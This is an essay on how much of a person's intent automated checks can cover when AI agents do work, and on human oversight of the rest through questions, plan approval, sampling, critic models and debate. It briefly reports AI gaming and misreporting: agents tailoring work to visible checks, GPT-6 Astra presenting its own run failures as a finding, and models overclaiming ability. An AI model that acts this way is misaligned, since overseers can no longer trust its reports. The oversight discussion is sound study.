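Anthropic (2026) classified the main output of conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. In work conversations, the most common were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). These figures exclude Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

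Outputs outside the technical sixth can also include checkable requirements. A financial report, for example, can contain hundreds of figures that a verifier can compare with their sources, as the nine kinds of criteria in the banking study illustrate. Technical outputs can also require judgement, since a program that passes all its tests can still be confusing to use. Most outputs mix exact requirements with matters of judgement, and a count of output types doesn't measure how much of each there is. Criteria for prose can still be hard to automate, and in Han and Kim's experiment the editor moved none of 75 criteria into ready-made code.

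Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and short answers left the least, while websites, games and presentations left the most. This rating is closer to checkability but doesn't measure it. The original text largely determines a translation, yet a simple program can't tell whether the translation is faithful. A program can easily test whether a game starts and keeps score correctly, even though designing the game involves hundreds of open choices.

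Human involvement varies even for the same kind of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. Over 13 rounds, a person has many chances to notice a problem and add a requirement they forgot, whereas someone who writes a single prompt has to think of that requirement beforehand or catch the problem at the end.

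Sessions are also a poor measure of working time. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounts for 33.7% of researchers' sessions with Claude but an estimated 27.6% of their time. The scientists in that study considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analyzing it. If people mostly delegate what AI already does well, and more readily trust it with work they can check, usage data will overstate how checkable their jobs are.

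Success rates from the same kind of data don't show how much of real intent can be checked. In its January report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. But The Decoder explains that the report's measures come from Claude's analysis of transcripts, and a transcript may show that a user was satisfied without showing whether the work they received was right. Even a reliable success rate would measure how well the model performs, and models can fail at tasks that are easy to check.

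These data also describe one company's customers over short periods. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks on Claude's website fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months. Any estimate based on the mix of requests would therefore soon be out of date. Outsiders can do little to correct for these limits. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies often analyse usage to answer their own questions, while public collections of conversations lean towards casual use.

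Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users may indicate what kind of work usage data miss. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation. Experienced people may apply more standards they have never written down. The survey can't establish this because it asked what AI could do, not whether the results could be checked. The sample was also unrepresentative, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

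### Why benchmarks favour clear tasks

Benchmarks include few tasks that are hard to judge, because their developers have to grade many attempts at a reasonable cost. SWE-Clar, for example, left out some design work for this reason. This selection probably affects long projects most, because they involve more decisions about what matters and what can wait.

The clear tasks that remain in a benchmark are also the ones on which models do best, partly because an agent that can test its own work can keep improving it until it passes. Suppose that 40% of the tasks in a job are clear and 60% are vague, and that an agent succeeds at 90% of the clear ones and half of the vague ones. The agent would score 90% on a benchmark of clear tasks but succeed at only 66% of the tasks in the job. Tests can also overstate success within a single task, as when the maintainers in METR's study rejected patches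 that had passed the tests.

A fairer sample would come from ordinary work. Before starting a task, an engineer could save the state of the project and write down the broad intent. After finishing the task, the engineer could have an agent attempt it from the saved state, and could judge the result quickly, having just done the same work. If each judgement took 5% of the time the task took, the engineer could judge twenty attempts in the time it took to do the task once. This would bring in many tasks that benchmarks now exclude, but it would still miss some of the vaguest, such as strategy papers and exploratory research, which even the person who did them may struggle to grade.

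In mathematics, by contrast, the checks are excellent, but mathematicians dispute whether passing them is the goal. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

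The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later illustrates their point. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but not that anyone has learned why the hypothesis is true. The checks almost completely cover an instruction to prove the statement, but only part of the intent if the goal is for mathematicians to understand prime numbers better. The medallists' statement is an argument about what mathematics is for and doesn't measure how often solutions fail to bring understanding. Purposes also differ, and a cryptographer who only needs to know that a theorem is true may be happy with a proof that nobody understands.

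### The figures side by side

| Figure | What it is a share of | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| 44.0% clear and observable | Candidate instructions in coding agents' context files | The model's labels were too generous |
| 27.7% clear and observable | Genuine instructions in the human-checked sample of those files | One reviewer; counts only evidence in the finished work |
| About 20% with a working script | Candidate instructions in the same files | Small models wrote the scripts; extrapolates from 94 scripts |
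| 13% to 80% verifiable | Shared preference that the full model can predict | Programs may exploit surface clues; some tasks pool groups with different rules |
| 57% to 92% articulable | The same, for the seven tasks in the table above | Missed criteria lower it; a weak full model raises it |
| About a sixth code or technical work | Conversations in Claude's chat product and Cowork | One company; output type doesn't determine checkability |
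| 33.7% of sessions, 27.6% of time | Researchers' use of Claude for data analysis, and their working time | People choose what to delegate |

These figures can't be combined into a single percentage. They can't be added because they count different things, such as instructions about file names, votes on stories and conversations about spreadsheets. They can't be multiplied because they don't describe successive stages of the same work. The counts also don't measure importance. A context file's rule against publishing passwords and its rule about indentation each count as one instruction, so a verifier could cover 90% of the instructions and miss the most important one. Intent also includes requirements that people haven't yet realised they have. No one can count these, so the total number of requirements is unknown even for a single instruction.

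## Overseeing what no check covers

People can start overseeing the requirements that no verifier covers before they know how many there are. For each one, they can ask why it has no verifier, because the reason usually indicates what kind of human attention would help.

| Why no check covers it | Form of oversight | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows the missing fact or definition, but the agent doesn't | A question, or approval of a plan | A few minutes, and the agent waits | Whatever neither side thinks of |
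| It is a matter of taste | A decision by the person whose taste it is | One look at each piece, or at a template | Other people's reactions |
| The outcome comes later | Reversible steps, a small first batch and a measurement on a fixed date | Delay and record-keeping | Small effects |
| Checking every piece costs too much | A random sample | Reading time for each item | Rare faults |

Asking works well when the owner can fill the gap from memory, for example by saying whether a disputed invoice counts as overdue. If the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong and losing $200 worth of goodwill, asking saves $20 on average and takes about a minute of the owner's time. But an agent that asks twenty such questions hands much of the job back to the owner. It should collect its questions and drop those whose answers wouldn't change what it does.

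Reviewing a plan before approving it can catch assumptions that nobody thought to ask about. A useful plan for the reminders would name the customer list, the number of records to merge and the number of messages to send. It would also state the choices the agent has made for the owner, such as skipping three customers who dispute their invoices. The benefit depends on a person reading the plan. In the TiGanEval tests, where nobody reviewed the plans, agents that wrote one first did no better than agents that didn't.

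The person approving also has to understand what they see. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) examines 18 public accounts of people building software with AI. One person rebuilt her project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. A reviewer gave another person two suggestions, and he or she carried out the one that could be restated as an instruction but abandoned the one that required further judgement. These cases are few and self-reported, and Sato presents the pattern only as a candidate for further study. Still, a plan for the owner should describe effects on customers rather than database operations.

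On matters of taste, one approval can cover a lot of work if the agent reuses what the person approved. For example, the person can approve a message template, and the agent then fills in only names, amounts and dates. If the agent writes each message from scratch, approving the first doesn't cover the rest. Direct approval is most useful where written criteria capture little of what people prefer, as with the votes on short stories in CreativePreferences.

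When the outcome comes later, the aim is to limit the damage until then. An agent can hide merged customer records for three months instead of deleting them, which takes a little storage and makes a wrong merge easy to undo. It can't take back an email that a customer has read, but it can send the first five reminders and wait two days before sending the rest.

### What a sample can show

Suppose that an agent at a larger company sends thousands of reminders, and an employee reads 60 of them, chosen at random, without finding a fault. As with the audit of 59 accepted reminders, the company can then be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 5%. For *n* clean items, the limit is

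$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so halving it takes twice as much reading. Finding one fault among the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%, and finding two raises it to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the employee notices every fault. If they notice only 70%, a clean sample supports a limit of 7%, not 5%.

A sample of this size will usually miss rare faults. If one reminder in a thousand goes to the wrong person and discloses a customer's debts, a sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including one. A company that sends 20,000 reminders a year would make this mistake about 20 times, and its review would probably find none of them.

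An exact check should rule out the worst of these faults, because reading more messages at random is a slow way to find them. For example, the agent can be allowed to send only to the address in the customer's record. The employee can then read every message in the groups where a fault would do the most harm, such as large debts and customers with open complaints, and sample the others. The employee shouldn't disclose to the agent in advance which messages will be read, because some agents tailor their work to the checks they can see.

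The owner of the small business doesn't need to sample at all. Thirty reminders a month take about fifteen minutes to read.

### Payment without pressure

The last clause of the owner's instruction, "so that they pay without feeling pressed", needs several kinds of oversight. It also leaves a choice open, since firmer wording might bring in more money but upset more people. The agent should ask whether the owner would rather risk slower payment or upset customers. Suppose the owner would rather wait two more weeks for the money than lose a regular customer. The agent can then draft a template to suit, which the owner approves.

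That approval settles whether the reminder is friendly enough for the owner, but only the customers know whether they feel pressed. The template can include a line inviting them to ask for more time, which gives them an easy way to object. After the first five messages, the owner could phone one or two customers they know well. If anyone sounds hurt, the owner can reword the remaining messages before sending them.

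Thirty days later, the owner counts payments, complaints and requests for more time. These counts would reveal a disaster, but they are little help in fine-tuning the wording. Suppose 60% of customers pay within 30 days of the current reminder, and a new version would raise this to 70%. The owner would need about 350 customers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 30 reminders a month, that would take almost two years. A change in how many customers feel pressed would be even harder to detect, because most of them would never mention it. The owner will therefore always have to judge this part of the instruction.

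### What economics and law teach about unverifiable terms

Judging the agent only by the money collected, the one result that is easy to count, can be worse for the owner than rewarding nothing. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can't measure some of them, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

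In the simplest case there are two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, and the worker doesn't mind risk. The best bonus per unit of measured work is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \cdot k$$

where *B₁* and *B₂* are what an extra unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and *k* is how much effort on the second task the worker gives up for each extra unit on the first. (In the original notation, *k* is a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort.) Suppose that effort spent on collecting money is worth $10 a unit and effort spent on goodwill is worth $8. If each extra unit of collecting displaces half a unit of goodwill, the best bonus is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = $6. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus falls to $2. If goodwill is worth $12, the formula gives −$2, and the employer should pay a fixed wage instead of any bonus for collecting.

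A fixed wage works only if the worker does some of both tasks anyway, from habit or pride. An AI agent doesn't tire or earn a wage, so the comparison is loose, but training on a measured reward creates the same trade-off. Rewarding a model for money collected could teach it to write harsher messages. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that easily measured tasks don't compete with those that are harder to measure. The owner could have one agent merge records under strict tests and another draft the reminders, with no target for money collected.

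Contracts between people face a similar problem. Economists call a contract term *verifiable* if a court could establish whether someone kept it. A business owner and a freelance writer may both know that a letter is rude, but neither could easily prove it to a judge. Contracts are also incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the missing term.

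They propose building AI that can fill gaps from the same shared norms, since no list of terms will be complete. The paper presents an argument and a research agenda but reports no experiment. Current language models have learned many customs from text, and few would need to be told not to insult a customer. But they still miss requirements that depend on the particular case, as the TiGanEval agents did when they charged customers twice.

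US contract law also has a useful rule for work that must satisfy the buyer. If the work is a matter of personal taste, such as a portrait, the buyer may refuse it as long as the dissatisfaction is honest. If it is a matter of function, such as a boiler, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. Economists have added that a contract that can't cover every case should at least settle who decides the rest. For the owner, this means telling the agent when to stop and hand over. For example, if a customer replies that her husband has just died, no template applies, and the agent should pass the message on instead of improvising.

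### Reports that list what was not verified

People can oversee what no check covers only if they know what it includes. An agent's final message often lists what it did and leaves out what nobody tested. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this in their instructions for coding agents. (A *harness* is the software that runs the agent, gives it tools and decides when it may stop.) Some of the instructions require an agent that can't run its work to call it "unverified" instead of done. A separate model, the *critic*, must test each requirement by running the work, and must report what it couldn't test and why. It must mark anything visual it hasn't looked at as "unverified: not viewed".

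The study compared 17 ways of organising such checks, using seven coding models. Left alone, the agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits, depending on the model, before editing again or stopping. Telling an agent to recheck its work at the end helped somewhat, but the designs that helped most were also expensive. A separate critic gave more improvement for its cost. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands, it raised the success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and the cost by 13% to 25%. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it raised the success rate by 3.9 to 6.6 points and the cost by at most 4%.

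In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contained an internet address. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but it missed the date when the critic tried a line with the date before the address. The agent then fixed the pattern.

These gains are evidence for independent review but not for reporting unverified items, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test that instruction separately. Their critic also reports to the agent rather than to a person, and its form only lets it mark each requirement as met or not met. Since the critic must withhold approval whenever it can't confirm something, the agent may try to repair work that was fine. In the standard version, the harness accepts the revised work without a second review, so the critic's list may not match the final work.

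A report for a person therefore needs a third value and has to describe the finished work. For the owner, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence, or why there is none |
|---|---|---|
| One reminder to each customer with an overdue invoice | Met | The query found no violations among 31 customers |
| No reminder to anyone who has paid | Unverified | No access to the bank account; the accounts are a day old |
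| The reminder is friendly | Met | The owner approved the template |
| The customers do not feel pressed | Unverified | No complaints from the first five, which is weak evidence |
| The customers pay | Unverified | Count payments after 30 days |

The second row alone justifies the report, because the owner can settle it in two minutes by checking the banking app. The list should start with whatever could do the most harm, since few people will read forty lines of minor doubts.

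The agent shouldn't fill in the status column itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as a recently published one. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will still claim it can automate such research.

### Help for human reviewers

A model can also point out possible faults to a person, who then decides whether they are real. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) by training a model to critique code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model found more bugs than the human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone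 and reported fewer that didn't exist. They mainly helped by filtering out false alarms rather than by finding bugs the model had missed.

*Debate* is a more ambitious method in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories that only the models could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Much of the benefit may have come from access to the evidence, because the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used models as judges and got mixed results on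 tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to draw on.

Debate is therefore most promising for facts buried in long records, such as whether "A. Berg" and "Anna Berg" are the same customer. No experiment of this kind shows that debate can settle matters of taste, where the judge might simply side with the better speaker.

Discussion between experts can help even with judgements of quality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) created a benchmark of research judgement. Four AI safety researchers scored each set of research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched the other pair's 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68%, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Persuasion within a pair can't explain the increase, because the comparison is with people outside the conversation.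 However, part of the increase comes from leaving out the less confident judgements, and some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

### How reliable expert judgement is

The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, all written by a model. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher felt strongly and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Even on these clear cases, they estimate that another researcher would agree only 77% of the time. The figure is 83% for the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals. Experts' verdicts must be less reliable on typical proposals, which differ less.

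Claude Fable 5, the best model tested in August, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. That is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing, because with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points. Its agreement rose to 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents at the time.

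The benchmark measures agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it can't show whether the experts were right. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time.

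Experts are more reliable when they judge finished work against a standard they apply every day. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand as it would an employee's. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test, so its report would have passed a check that it contained a finding.

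Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an employer would accept a model's work. The finding is based on one organisation's standard and a handful of tasks. Grading each task also takes time from someone who could have been doing the work.

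### Will better verifiers take over?

Some people expect the part that no check covers to shrink as models improve. They can cite work that has already moved from people to models. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart task from their study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now automates part of that work. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's freelance project with a paid professional's. When the index appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5.

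Both examples show agents doing better work, not verifiers covering more of the intent. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less oversight, but someone has to establish that it makes fewer, and in both studies people did. The evidence that models are becoming better judges is more mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted. Baig and colleagues nevertheless think future models could close the gap on their benchmark.

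Progress is fastest once somebody has turned a vague aim into a measurement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measured. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. But the team chose these faults partly because benchmarks could show whether a fix worked. They cite an argument that automating hard-to-supervise research can be dangerous, because flawed human judgement lets errors pass unnoticed.

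Others hold that some decisions should stay with people however good verifiers become. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. European data protection law takes a milder position, giving people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. On this view, accuracy matters, but the person affected is also owed a decision by someone who can be held accountable for it.

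A human decision can be an empty formality. A manager who approves 200 plans a day isn't really deciding anything, and may pass mistakes that a verifier would have caught. This is a good reason not to spread human attention thinly, but it doesn't show that nobody should decide.

The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they mostly have different requirements in mind. Better models and wider access to records should reduce the gaps that come from missing facts and expensive checks. In matters of taste, a model may learn to predict what the owner would choose, and the owner may reasonably let it choose when little is at stake. The owner still decides whether to give that permission and can withdraw it. After a year of reading reminders and finding nothing to correct, the owner could let the agent send first reminders on its own, but continue to review final demands and anything addressed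 to the customer whose husband has died.
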